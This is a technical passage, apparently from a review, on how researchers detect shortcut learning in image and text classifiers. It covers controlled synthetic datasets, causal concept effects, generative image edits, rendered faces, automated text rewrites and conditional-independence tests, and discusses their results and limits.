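Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, had found a similar order by another method. They rendered ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained networks on images in which two of these factors each predicted the label perfectly. They trained a linear classifier to read each factor from the networks' upper layers. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was even harder to read than before training, although it predicted every label. The experiment measured how well the networks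 encoded each factor, so it did not show which factors they used to classify images.

The same order already held in networks with random weights. Hermann and Lampinen therefore suggest predicting which factors training will favour by applying a decoder to an untrained network, which takes little compute. The result agrees with the complexity explanation, since a linear decoder can recover a factor only if the network represents it in a simple form.

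### Predictive factors against easily extracted ones

A network can also rely more on an easily learned factor than on a harder one that predicts the label better. Hermann and Lampinen showed this using strings of 32 binary digits. The first half encoded an easy factor that a single linear layer could extract, and the second half encoded a difficult one that depended on a combination of digits, such as whether two digits differ, and could not be inferred from any single digit. The difficult factor matched the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the easy one did, and measured the network's use of each factor on test data in which the other was uninformative.

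When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the difficult one. If the two features match the label independently, the odds of a match are 9 to 1 for the difficult feature and only 4 to 1 for the easy one, so the most accurate classifier would follow the difficult feature whenever they disagree. The network was therefore less accurate than it could have been, and the correlations in the data can't explain why it relied more on the easy feature.

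Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate the two influences mathematically. The predictivity of a factor is how often it indicates the correct label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden factors: z_s, the potential shortcut, and z_c, the core factor that designers would want the network to use. Both have a normal distribution with variance 1 and means yμ_s and yμ_c. The sign of a factor then matches the label with probability

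ρ = Φ(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%. The network doesn't receive the factors themselves but a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without changing what it reveals about the label. (Availability can also be lowered by passing a factor through random nonlinear layers, which a network must learn to undo.)

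To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues test the network on an evenly spaced grid of factor values. If A_s and A_c are the shares of outputs that agree with the sign of each factor, their measure amounts to

reliance = |2A_s − 1| − |2A_c − 1|.

Reliance is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core factor. The network in the cross-tabulation agreed with colour on 93.2% of images and with shape on 56.2%, so its reliance on colour would be 0.864 − 0.124 = 0.74. The researchers then subtract the reliance of the statistically optimal classifier and call the remainder shortcut bias, because the optimal classifier may also use a spurious factor, as with the blurry outlines.

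With a core predictivity of 90%, networks relied more on the more available factor when both factors were equally predictive, and with enough amplification they did so even when that factor was less predictive. The shortcut bias in one such case was 0.53. Bias was greater in deeper networks and comparatively small in networks without nonlinear units.

The theory in the same work considers very wide networks with a single hidden layer. A linear network of this kind has no bias towards available factors. With ReLU units, the most common nonlinearity, the output is more sensitive to the shortcut if

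α_s μ_s > α_c μ_c.

For a core predictivity of 90% and a shortcut predictivity of 85%, the means are 1.28 and 1.04, so the shortcut has more influence once it is amplified 1.24 times as much as the core factor. If the shortcut's predictivity is 60%, it must be amplified about five times as much. These thresholds are rough because the proof approximates the network's behaviour and assumes that the factors vary little within each class. The difference in sensitivity also appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure used in the proof. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the bias but gives little indication of its size in a trained network.

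The result also held for images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours depended on the two factors, and varied how many pixels each shape covered. ResNet-18 relied on the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less well. This may help explain why classifiers of photographs often rely on the background, which usually covers more pixels than the object.

### Current architectures and generative classifiers

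Most of these experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, used convolutional networks trained from scratch. Many image classifiers now start from transformers trained on very large image collections, sometimes with captions. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* extends the design to such models. It tests ResNet and its modern successor ConvNeXt, the transformers ViT and Swin, DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns from images and text. Researchers are also still building controlled datasets, such as cFMNIST, which *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses to test a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer.

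A ranking of factors measured on networks trained from scratch may not hold for pretrained ones. In DiagViB-6, the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet used position as a shortcut less often than the networks trained from scratch, and it used hue as a shortcut when the target was position. Eulig and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which they say made the network partly insensitive to position because ImageNet labels carry little information about where an object is.

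A larger change is to replace the training objective. Ordinary classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the input given each label, and then chooses the label with Bayes' rule. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) argues that generative classifiers are less likely to rely on shortcuts because they have to model the whole image, including the shape, whereas a discriminative network can stop learning once it can predict the label from colour.

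The image classifier uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. It adds noise to the test image, removes it once for each candidate label, and picks the label with the smallest error. The text classifier uses a language model trained to predict each comment after a marker for its class. Both were compared with ordinary training on five public benchmarks, by accuracy on data from the training source and on data where the shortcut fails. The second kind of data is the group with the lowest accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, images from a new hospital for Camelyon, and later images from the region with the lowest accuracy for FMoW.

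| Benchmark and task | Ordinary, same source | Ordinary, shortcut fails | Generative, same source | Generative, shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

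The generative classifiers did better on all five when the shortcut failed, but the size of the advantage varied. On CelebA, a discriminative method that balances the classes reached 68.9%, almost the same as the generative 69.4%. On CivilComments, the generative classifier lost more than ten points on ordinary test data. The work's title also overstates its results, since a 17-point gap on Waterbirds suggests that the generative classifier still uses the background to some extent.

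Li and colleagues tested their explanation on CivilComments by tracking the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. In the discriminative model, the gradient from examples that fit the shortcut soon shrank towards zero. In the generative model, it rose slightly and stayed similar for examples with and without the shortcut. Two other explanations did not fit the results. Training one model to predict both the text and the label left worst-group accuracy at 35%, compared with 61% for the generative classifier of the same size and architecture. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds.

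The benchmarks contain many factors that nobody set, so the researchers also built a dataset from three kinds of numerical features. The core feature is the label y plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ = 0.15. The spurious feature equals yB in 90% of examples and −yB in the rest, where B sets its scale. More than a thousand other features are pure noise. The researchers compared logistic regression, a discriminative method, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a normal distribution to each class.

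LDA does well here because the core feature has much more influence on its decision than the spurious feature, whatever the spurious feature's scale B. When features are independent within each class, LDA weights each one by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. This weight is 2/0.15², or about 89, for the core feature and 1.6B/(0.36B²), or about 4.4/B, for the spurious feature. A typical core value is 1 and the spurious value is B, so they contribute about 89 and 4.4 to the decision. Logistic regression instead favors the boundary with the widest margin around the training examples, and a larger B makes the spurious feature more useful for that.

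In the experiment, LDA gave the spurious feature almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. But when Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both kinds of test data. By the same calculation, the core feature then contributes 5.6, only slightly more than the spurious feature's 4.4. The advantage of generative classifiers thus depends on the core feature being more consistent than the spurious one. Generative classifiers also need a lot of computation, because they must process each input once per class, and diffusion models must do so with many samples of noise. The researchers consider the amount currently required impractical.

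### Simulated brain images

In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023) simulate brain scans by deforming an average scan. Each simulated patient gets a different deformation of the whole brain. A local deformation in the left insular cortex represents a disease, and another local deformation elsewhere is the spurious factor, which they call the bias effect. All the deformations come from statistical models of 50 real scans, so they stay within the range of normal anatomy.

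Each dataset has 2,002 three-dimensional images, about half of them with the disease. The researchers made three versions with the same simulated patients: one without the bias effect, one with the effect next to the diseased region, and one with it in the opposite half of the brain. In the two versions with the effect, it appears in 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the others. The researchers trained the same convolutional network on each version, with the same starting weights and the same division into training and test images. Any difference in the results must therefore come from the bias effect.

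The network's overall accuracy was 84.8% without the bias effect, 87.7% with the effect nearby and 86.8% with it far away. Judged by accuracy alone, the shortcut would have looked like an improvement. With the effect nearby, however, the network detected the disease in 93.9% of diseased brains that had the effect but only 73.5% of those that lacked it. It also misclassified 26.8% of healthy brains with the effect as diseased, compared with 7.8% of those without it.

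| Position of the bias effect | Added gap in detection rate | Added gap in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Near the diseased region | 22.1 points | 20.3 points |
| Far from it | 17.4 points | 11.9 points |

The added gap is the difference between brains with and without the effect, minus the same difference in the version where no brain had the effect. These gaps aren't necessarily a flaw in the network. In this dataset, a brain with the bias effect has a 70% chance of being diseased, so the shortcut improves predictions when the disease is hard to see, as it did with the blurry outlines.

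Researchers can also use the version without a bias effect to judge remedies. Stanley and colleagues found that weighting the rarer combinations of disease and bias effect more heavily during training almost entirely removed the gaps. A method that makes the network unlearn the bias effect left a gap of 12.2 points in detection when the effect was nearby, although a classifier attached to the network's internal features could no longer predict which brains had the effect. That classifier's failure therefore did not show that the output had become independent of the effect.

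A third remedy, a separate model for each group, produced large gaps even in the version where no brain had the bias effect, because one group contained far more diseased brains than the other. On real scans, researchers might easily have blamed these gaps on anatomy.

Other researchers have since used the same simulator to test remedies. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a method in which a second network, trained on some task-relevant data, guides the first. Compared with ordinary training on biased images, the method reduced the gap in detection but didn't close it. All of the images used, including those for choosing between versions of the model, had the same bias, as often happens in hospitals that can't collect balanced data.

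### Whether such data are toys

A network's behaviour on coloured digits or deformed template brains may reveal little about its behaviour on photographs or patients' scans. Stanley and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work, since images of 28 by 28 pixels are very different from scans with millions of measured points. The objection also applies, less strongly, to their own data. They tested a single architecture, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2024 survey, points out that real scans contain many interacting biases, while the simulator produces local deformations or changes in intensity.

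Eulig and colleagues reply that their benchmark is a necessary but not sufficient test. A network that can't separate hue from shape in simple images is unlikely to manage it in a street scene, but one that passes may still fail there. This is a reasonable defence of using the benchmark to find weaknesses, but it gives less support to claims that a new method has overcome shortcuts.

Another reply is that the correlations themselves are realistic. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) cites findings that object location and colour correlate with particular classes in natural datasets too, and that networks trained on such data often predict the class from such a shortcut alone.

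Hermann and colleagues offer the best evidence because they repeated their experiment on photographs. They selected images from Waterbirds so that the type of bird was 99% predictive of the label, and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18's accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much more than the optimal classifier's would have. Accuracy on these birds rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour, as the idea of availability predicts. The result was similar for faces from CelebA, where smiling influenced whether faces were classified as attractive.

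The general finding that availability can outweigh predictivity transfers from these experiments, but the rankings of particular factors transfer less well. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks encoded shape better than texture when both predicted the label, and ResNet-18 never used texture as a shortcut in DiagViB-6. Yet networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture more than by shape. The conflict probably comes from how the programs draw texture. In DiagViB-6, texture was hard to recognise even without a competing factor, whereas an animal's fur can fill much of a photograph. Eulig and colleagues warn that their choice of classes for each factor is arbitrary and that their results are not a general ranking of factors. Finding out whether an existing network recognises cats by their fur therefore requires testing that network on pictures of cats.

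## Changing one factor of an input and measuring the output

To find out whether a trained network recognises cats by their fur, one can take a picture of a cat, change the fur, and compare the outputs for the two versions. This works on any network that accepts new inputs, even if its training data are secret. The hard part is changing the fur without changing anything else in the picture.

### The causal concept effect

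Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, express the result of such a comparison as a single number. Let C be a factor that is either present (1) or absent (0), and let f be the probability that the network gives to some class. The causal concept effect is

E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)],

where E stands for the average over images. If a program can draw every image twice, once with the factor and once without it, the effect is simply the average difference between the two outputs in each pair.

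Leaving out the "do" gives the observed difference, E[f | C = 1] − E[f | C = 0], which compares images that happen to have the factor with images that don't. If cars and bicycles often appear in the same street scenes, a network's output for "bicycle" will be higher on images with cars, even if erasing the cars would not change any output.

Goyal and colleagues measured both quantities on images of a single bar, which was either horizontal or vertical and either red or green. They trained small networks to classify bars by orientation and varied how often the bars of each orientation were red.

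| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal concept effect of colour | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The network in the top row did not use colour, and its observed difference of 0.21 comes from the correlation between colour and orientation in the data. If both orientations are equally common, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so a perfect network outputs "horizontal" more often for red bars. In the bottom row, the observed difference would be 0.98 for a perfect network and 1.00 for one that used only colour. These values are so close that they hardly distinguish the two, but the causal effect of 0.58 shows that this network used both colour and orientation.

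The causal concept effect can also miss a factor that a network uses, because positive and negative changes cancel in the average. The network in an earlier example outputs "square" for red objects on dark backgrounds and blue objects on light ones. Recolouring an object always flips the output, but half of the flips are to "square" and half are away from it, so the causal concept effect of colour is zero. Averaging the absolute differences avoids this problem but counts every random fluctuation in the output as an effect.

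### Direct and total effects

When one factor causes another, "changing the shape" can mean two things. The program that draws squares and circles picks the shape first, then gives it that shape's usual colour 95% of the time. Redrawing a red square as a red circle keeps the colour fixed, so the change in the output is the direct effect of shape. Setting the shape to "circle" and letting the program choose the colour as usual gives the total effect.

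For a network that uses only colour, the direct effect of shape is zero. The total effect is 0.9, because setting the shape to "square" makes 95% of the objects red and setting it to "circle" makes 5% of them red. The total effect helps predict how outputs will change if squares become more common, while the direct effect shows whether the network uses shape. Goyal and colleagues define their measure as a direct effect. They draw values for all the factors, then overwrite one and leave the others as they are. They note that this may be impossible if some factors exclude each other.

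*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that predicts a patient's recovery time from their initial health, treatment and follow-up care. Initial health influences the choice of treatment, and both influence the follow-up care. The total effect of poor health on the prediction therefore includes the effect of a more aggressive treatment, while the direct effect doesn't.

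They add another quantity, the intrinsic contribution, which credits a factor only with the variation it doesn't inherit from its causes. They compare it to a relay race, where a runner who receives the baton late is responsible only for any further delay. For the colour-reading network, with variance as the measure, this would attribute 81% of the variation in the output to shape and 19% to colour, since colour mostly follows shape. These numbers sensibly describe where the variation comes from, but they would badly mislead someone who wanted to know what the network uses. The calculation also requires a known causal graph with no hidden common causes.

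### Gradual edits of cats and dogs

Most photographs can't be regenerated with one factor changed, so researchers increasingly edit them with generative models. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) uses a diffusion model that follows written instructions such as "change the fur color to black". At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction with the instruction and one without it, and a setting called the guidance scale multiplies the difference between them. Raising the scale from about 1 to 15 turns one photograph into a series in which the fur gradually darkens.

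The researchers run the network on every picture in the series and calculate the expected property gradient magnitude,

score = (1/n) × Σ |∇f(xᵢ)|,

where n is the number of pictures and ∇f(xᵢ) is the slope of the output at picture i, estimated from the neighbouring pictures. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. With only two pictures, the score is the absolute difference between their outputs, which makes it a version of the causal concept effect for a single image.

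Changing a factor gradually can reveal effects that comparing only the two extremes would miss. Penzel and Denzler give the example of an age classifier and a young person whose brown hair gradually turns grey and then white. The classifier might output a higher age for grey hair, then a lower one for white hair because some young people bleach their hair.

A permutation test checks whether the output follows the edit at all. It shuffles the outputs among the steps 10,000 times and recalculates the score each time. If the outputs are noise, the score for the real order is similar to the shuffled scores. If the output drifts smoothly, neighbouring values are close together and shuffling separates them, so the real score is far below the shuffled ones.

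To try this out on networks with a known bias, Penzel and Denzler sorted photographs of cats and dogs by fur colour, using a model that answers questions about images. They trained the same convolutional architecture on a mixed set, on a set with only dark cats and light dogs, and on a set with the reverse. The test accuracies were:

| Training images | Mixed test set | Dark cats, light dogs | Light cats, dark dogs |
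|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 90.7% | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 69.4% | 93.9% | 45.8% |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 70.9% | 48.5% | 92.8% |

Accuracy falls from 93.9% to 45.8% when the colours are reversed, so the network trained on dark cats almost certainly uses fur colour. But a network that used only colour would get almost every reversed image wrong, so an accuracy close to half suggests that both biased networks also use other features of the animals.

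Penzel and Denzler then darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog. Both biased networks changed their answer during the series, one from "dog" to "cat" and the other from "cat" to "dog", and the network trained on mixed images answered "dog" throughout. The scores barely reflect this difference:

| Network | Fur score | Answer changes with fur | Background score | Answer changes with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
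| Mixed | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 | no |
| Dark cats | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 | no |
| Dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 | no |

This is probably because the score adds up movement in both directions. The series had about 90 steps, so a score of 0.0099 means the output moved roughly 90 percentage points in total. The unbiased network's probability for "cat" never rose above one half, so it must have gone up and down to move that far. This fluctuation raises the score much as the steady change of a biased network does.

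Averaging the outputs over more pictures makes bias easier to detect. For ten light dogs, the unbiased network scored 0.0060 and the biased ones scored 0.0086 and 0.0089. For ten dark cats with lightened fur, the unbiased network scored 0.0064 and the biased ones scored 0.0121 and 0.0108. Even then, whether the network's answer changed was a clearer sign of bias than the score.

All the effects in the table are statistically significant at the 1% level, including a background effect of 0.00006, because even a tiny drift passes the permutation test if it is smooth. Significance here means that the output follows the edit in this series of pictures. The effect may still be too small to matter, and another photograph may give a different result.

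The effect of changing one factor can differ greatly between photographs. Penzel and Denzler trained eight architectures to tell young faces from old ones and, after every round of training, tested them on a photograph of a young person with the hair greyed. Greying the hair changed the answer of a DenseNet that started from ImageNet weights at 86 of 101 checkpoints, but changed the answer of the same architecture with random starting weights at only 5, although their final accuracies were similar (85.8% and 84.2%). The effect also rose and fell sharply during training, so the network did not steadily learn to rely on hair colour. Greying the hair of another young person had almost no effect in any of the architectures. That person's visible makeup, which is strongly associated with youth in the dataset, may have outweighed the hair.

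### Pasted patches and a turntable

Some factors can be changed with simpler tools than a diffusion model. Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object, always at the same size and position, into photographs of bathrooms and shower rooms. For networks trained on data where the object appeared in 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the shower rooms, adding the object changed the output by 0.69 on average. They had to choose two scenes that are easy to confuse, because the networks did not use the object when the scenes looked clearly different.

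Penzel and Denzler used pasting to study a known bias in a public archive of skin photographs. Some of the archive's images of harmless moles come from a study of children in which doctors placed large coloured patches next to the moles. The researchers trained four architectures to tell moles from melanomas, once on data where half of the mole images contained patches and once on data without any. They then gradually blended patches into ten melanoma images that both versions classified correctly, using five different patches for each.

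| Architecture | Score, trained with patches | Score, trained without patches | Accuracy lost on images without patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.0053 | 0.0006 | 6.3 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0050 | 0.0002 | 6.3 points |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.0052 | 0.00001 | 8.3 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 | 4.0 points |

For the networks trained with patches, the last column compares accuracy on test data of the same kind with accuracy on test data without patches. The vision transformer, ViT-B/16, responded least to the patches and lost the least accuracy. On average, adding a coloured patch to an image of a melanoma switched the answer of the other three biased networks to "mole", but did not switch the answer of ViT-B/16.

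This evidence is more convincing than the score for the dog's fur. The biased ResNet18 scored nearly nine times as high as the unbiased one on the same images. Pasting a patch also covers some skin and creates an artificial edge, but the networks trained without patches were given the same edited images, and their outputs hardly changed. Statistical tests on unedited photographs had already linked the patches to the outputs of such classifiers.

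Researchers can also physically change a real object's position and photograph it again. Penzel and Denzler put a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and recorded a full rotation of each. They used CLIP, an OpenAI network that measures how similar an image is to a piece of text, to compare the images with ten descriptions of each toy. The similarity rose and fell with the angle, and the effect was significant for every toy. For the stegosaurus, the similarity was highest when the toy stood sideways to the camera.

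CLIP nevertheless matched every toy to the right animal throughout the rotation. Whether it "uses" orientation therefore depends on whether we measure the similarity or the chosen class. A turntable can't turn a toy upside down without more equipment, so the researchers also rotated a computer model of a frog around three axes, one degree at a time. They found the lowest similarities when the frog was upside down.

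### Rendered faces

If a scene exists as a computer model, a researcher can change one factor by changing one setting and rendering the image again. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues released *3DB* (2021), a library that uses photorealistic simulation in this way to test and debug vision models. *PUG* (2023) also provides photorealistic synthetic images with controllable content.

*Facing Asymmetry* (Büchner, Penzel and colleagues, 2024), a study of facial symmetry, is the most thorough use of rendering on existing classifiers. Networks that recognise emotions perform poorly on people with unilateral facial palsy, nerve damage that prevents one half of the face from moving normally. In the study, classifiers trained on a common dataset recognised 97.4% of healthy volunteers' expressions and 58.3% of patients'. The researchers suspected that the networks depended on symmetry, since their training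 data consist mostly of healthy faces.

They started with statistical tests on photographs of 36 healthy volunteers and 36 patients. For 17 classifiers, they tested whether the output for "happy" depended on facial symmetry among images of the same expression. They tested each classifier with two measures of symmetry, the presence or absence of palsy and the similarity between the two halves of the face. Of the 34 tests, 33 were significant.

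These results can't isolate symmetry, because the groups differed in other ways. For instance, the researchers recorded the volunteers with one camera system and the patients with another, so a network that responded to the camera might also have failed the test.

Rendering removes that problem. Büchner and colleagues used a 3D face model with separate parameters for identity, expression and pose. They multiplied the movement of the left half of the face by a number s, where 1 gives a symmetrical expression and 0 freezes that half. For each classifier and emotion, they searched for the expression that the classifier recognised best. They then rendered 200 faces at ten values of s and at 90 moments as the expression developed, with the camera and lighting fixed.

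Their score is the average slope of the output along s. Unlike the score for fur colour, it keeps its sign, so a positive value means higher outputs for more symmetrical faces. All 102 scores, one for each combination of the 17 classifiers and six emotions, were positive. They ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0373. At the highest score, each step towards symmetry raised the output for "surprise" by an average of 3.7 percentage points.

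The results on photographs and rendered faces support each other because they have different weaknesses. The photographs show real patients but don't control for other differences, such as the camera used. Rendering controls for those differences, so they can't explain the result on rendered faces. The rendered faces look unlike the photographs in the training data, and the networks might respond to them in an unusual way, but that can't explain the result on photographs.

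But another explanation also fits both results. Freezing half of a smile makes the face less symmetrical, but it also reduces the total movement. A network that responded to signs of happiness anywhere in the face, without comparing its two halves, would also give a lower output for both the rendered faces and the patients. Rendered images could help separate the two explanations, because a symmetrical face halfway through a smile has about as much total movement as a face with one half frozen and the other smiling fully. If the network responds to symmetry itself, its output should be higher for the symmetrical face.

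### Rewritten text

Deleting a single word from a text can change its correct label. For example, deleting "never" from a sentence usually reverses its meaning, which changes the label too. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for rewrites that remove a surface pattern and keep the label.

Their main task is natural language inference, where a network receives two sentences and has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Their method has several stages:

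1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A screening step keeps those where the classifier outputs the associated label too often on examples that have the pattern but a different label.
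4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern with as few changes as possible. The short program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the meaning still supports the same label. Failed attempts go back to GPT-4o with feedback.

The classifier counts as using a pattern if removing the pattern significantly lowers the probability the classifier assigns to the associated label, by more than three percentage points on average.

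The statistical filter selected ten patterns in MNLI, a large dataset for this task. Rewriting confirmed nine of them for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a related language model with more extensive pretraining. The results were the same for three random seeds. RoBERTa did not respond to three patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used, although both had learned from the same data. Neither model used a pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no". The odds of a contradiction are ten times as high when this pattern is present, so a network may not use a pattern even if it is very strongly correlated with a label in the data.

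Ravuru and Srivastava also tested sentiment classifiers. Individual words were again strongly associated with the labels, with odds ratios of about 5, but removing them had almost no effect. None of the 13 patterns they could test passed. They had expected this because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. The requirement that rewrites keep the label probably matters too. If a rewrite replaces one word of praise with another, the review remains positive and so should the output. The result therefore shows that no single word was indispensable, but the network could still rely entirely on words of praise and blame.

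On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, all ten selected patterns passed. Six of them contained words for demographic groups. As on MNLI, the rewrites normally removed all the verified patterns in a text at once, so the measured effect could have come from any of them. In a stricter test on CivilComments, which removed one pattern and kept the rest, nine of the ten still passed for BERT. Retraining BERT's last layer on data balanced for these nine patterns raised its worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, which is evidence that the patterns had influenced its answers.

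When the researchers checked 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label. If a faultless classifier followed the new meaning of the other six, its average probability for the old label could fall by up to six points, twice the threshold for counting a pattern as used. Label errors could therefore account for small effects, but not for much larger ones. RoBERTa didn't respond to four of the patterns, which suggests that the error is usually smaller than this worst case.

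### Side effects of an edit

A label that changes by accident is one example of a side effect, and side effects can distort the measurement. Suppose a network's output is b times X, where X is the overall brightness of an image, and does not depend on Z, the darkness of an animal's fur. An editor changes Z by one standard deviation but also shifts X by 0.3, so the output changes by 0.3b. If b = 2, the measured effect of fur darkness is 0.6, although the true effect is zero. Testing more images would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

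A side effect can also hide a real effect. If the output is aZ + bX, the same edit changes the output by a + 0.3b. When a equals −0.3b, the output stays the same and the network appears to ignore a factor that it uses.

If X can be measured, a second edit can separate the two effects. Suppose this edit is meant to change the brightness and shifts X by 1 and Z by 0.1. The measured changes are then

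a + 0.3b = 0.6 and 0.1a + b = 2,

which gives a = 0 and b = 2. The calculation assumes that the output depends on both factors linearly and that nothing else changed. Without those assumptions, one can still measure X before and after each edit and discard the pairs in which it moved too far.

Looking at the edited images catches the worst unintended changes. When Penzel and Denzler instructed their image editor to change the background and leave the fur alone, it sometimes changed the animal more than the background, and in one case it replaced the animal. They switched to a simple filter that brightens or darkens pixels near the edge of the picture. But at the stronger settings, the unbiased network began to misclassify some dogs as cats, and they suspect that the filter had also affected the animals.

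Edits with a known correct result provide another check, and Goyal and colleagues suggest two. Changing the label itself, for example turning a 3 into a 7, should have a large effect on a good classifier. Changing a dummy factor, assigned to images at random, should have none. On coloured digits, their editor produced an effect of 0.152 for the label, out of a maximum of 0.2, and 0.003 for the dummy factor. Failing either check strongly suggests a problem. Passing the second gives little reassurance, because a random dummy factor is unrelated to everything else in the images and the editor has no correlation to pick up. Editing a factor such as fur colour in a biased dataset is much more likely to change other factors too.

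The result also depends on which images are compared. Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder that took the factor as a separate input. They could compare two generated versions of an image, or compare the original with one generated version. For the bars with the strongest colour bias, the true effect was 0.58. Comparing two generated images gave 0.59, and comparing originals with generated images gave 0.30. The second method includes every flaw in the generated image in the measured difference, even flaws unrelated to colour.

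The true effect for the bars was known because a program had drawn them. Photographs of faces had no such reference, so the autoencoder's estimates for blond hair were compared with those of a different editor, StarGAN. The estimates were close, at 0.51 to 0.59 in the most biased dataset. This agreement is encouraging, but both editors might make the same mistake if they learned from similar photographs.

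### What an editor can learn from photographs

We can expect mistakes of this kind in general because programs that work differently can produce the same images equally often. Suppose a second program draws red and blue squares and circles in the opposite order, picking the colour at random and then giving it the usual shape 95% of the time. It produces each of the four combinations exactly as often as the original program, so no one could tell which program drew a set of images, however large the set.

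Changing the colour of a red square to blue produces a blue square in the original program, where colour has no influence on shape, and a blue circle in the second program, where colour determines shape. An editor that has learned only from the finished images could imitate either program. If it imitates the second, changing the colour also changes the shape, so a network that uses only shape will seem to use colour.

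The causal hierarchy theorem states this limitation in general terms. It concerns three levels of questions, which are association, intervention, and counterfactuals (what would have happened to a particular example under a change). As Büchner and colleagues summarise, answering a question at one level requires data from at least that level. Exceptions are rare in a mathematical sense. Penzel and Denzler report that Pan and Bareinboim's *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) applies the theorem to image editors. Even a model that has learned the distribution of its training images perfectly may have the wrong causal structure.

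Rendering and turntables avoid the problem because they produce interventional data directly. Penzel and Denzler's editor partly avoids it because its underlying model learned from pairs of images before and after an edit. But another generative model produced those pairs, and they may lack unusual edits, which is how the researchers explain the failures with backgrounds.

Pan and Bareinboim also propose a weaker requirement, under which an edit only has to be correct for a chosen "care set" of properties. Penzel and Denzler consider their own inspection of edited images a related idea. Inspection works for properties that people can see, such as the outline of an animal or the length of its hair. It is less reliable for slight changes in texture or brightness, which a person may overlook even if they affect the network's output. Intervening on the network's internal activations would not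 solve this, because the activations often mix several properties and nobody can check the result by eye.

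## Statistical tests on labelled real data

Reimers and colleagues designed their 2020 method for data such as images of skin lesions, where researchers can compare existing lesions but can't change a lesion's symmetry without changing its other features. The method needs only the factor's value, the label and the network's output for each image, so it also works on networks whose weights are secret.

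### Deriving the test from a causal graph

The method describes the training and use of a network as a structural causal model. The label and the process that produces examples of each class determine the training set and the features of new images. Training on that set produces the network's weights. The output P is a function of the weights and some features of the image, and the question is whether the factor X is one of those features.

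```
         ┌──► training set ──► weights ──┐
label ───┼──► other features ────────────┼──► output P
         └──► factor X ─ ─ ─ ─ ? ─ ─ ─ ─ ┘
```

The argument relies on Reichenbach's common cause principle, which holds that if two variables are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or a third variable causes both. Suppose that X and P are dependent. There are three possible explanations:

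1. The output causes the factor. This is impossible, because the network calculates its output after the image exists.
2. A common cause affects both. In the graph, only the label can do this, so comparing images with the same label rules it out.
3. The factor causes the output, which means that the network uses it.

If X and P are still dependent given the label Y, only the third explanation remains. This is the same independence condition as for anticausal prediction, but here a violation is treated as evidence that the classifier uses X.

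The graph defines the "other features" as independent of X. It therefore assumes that, once the label is fixed, nothing the network could use varies with X except X itself. This is a strong assumption, and real images often violate it.

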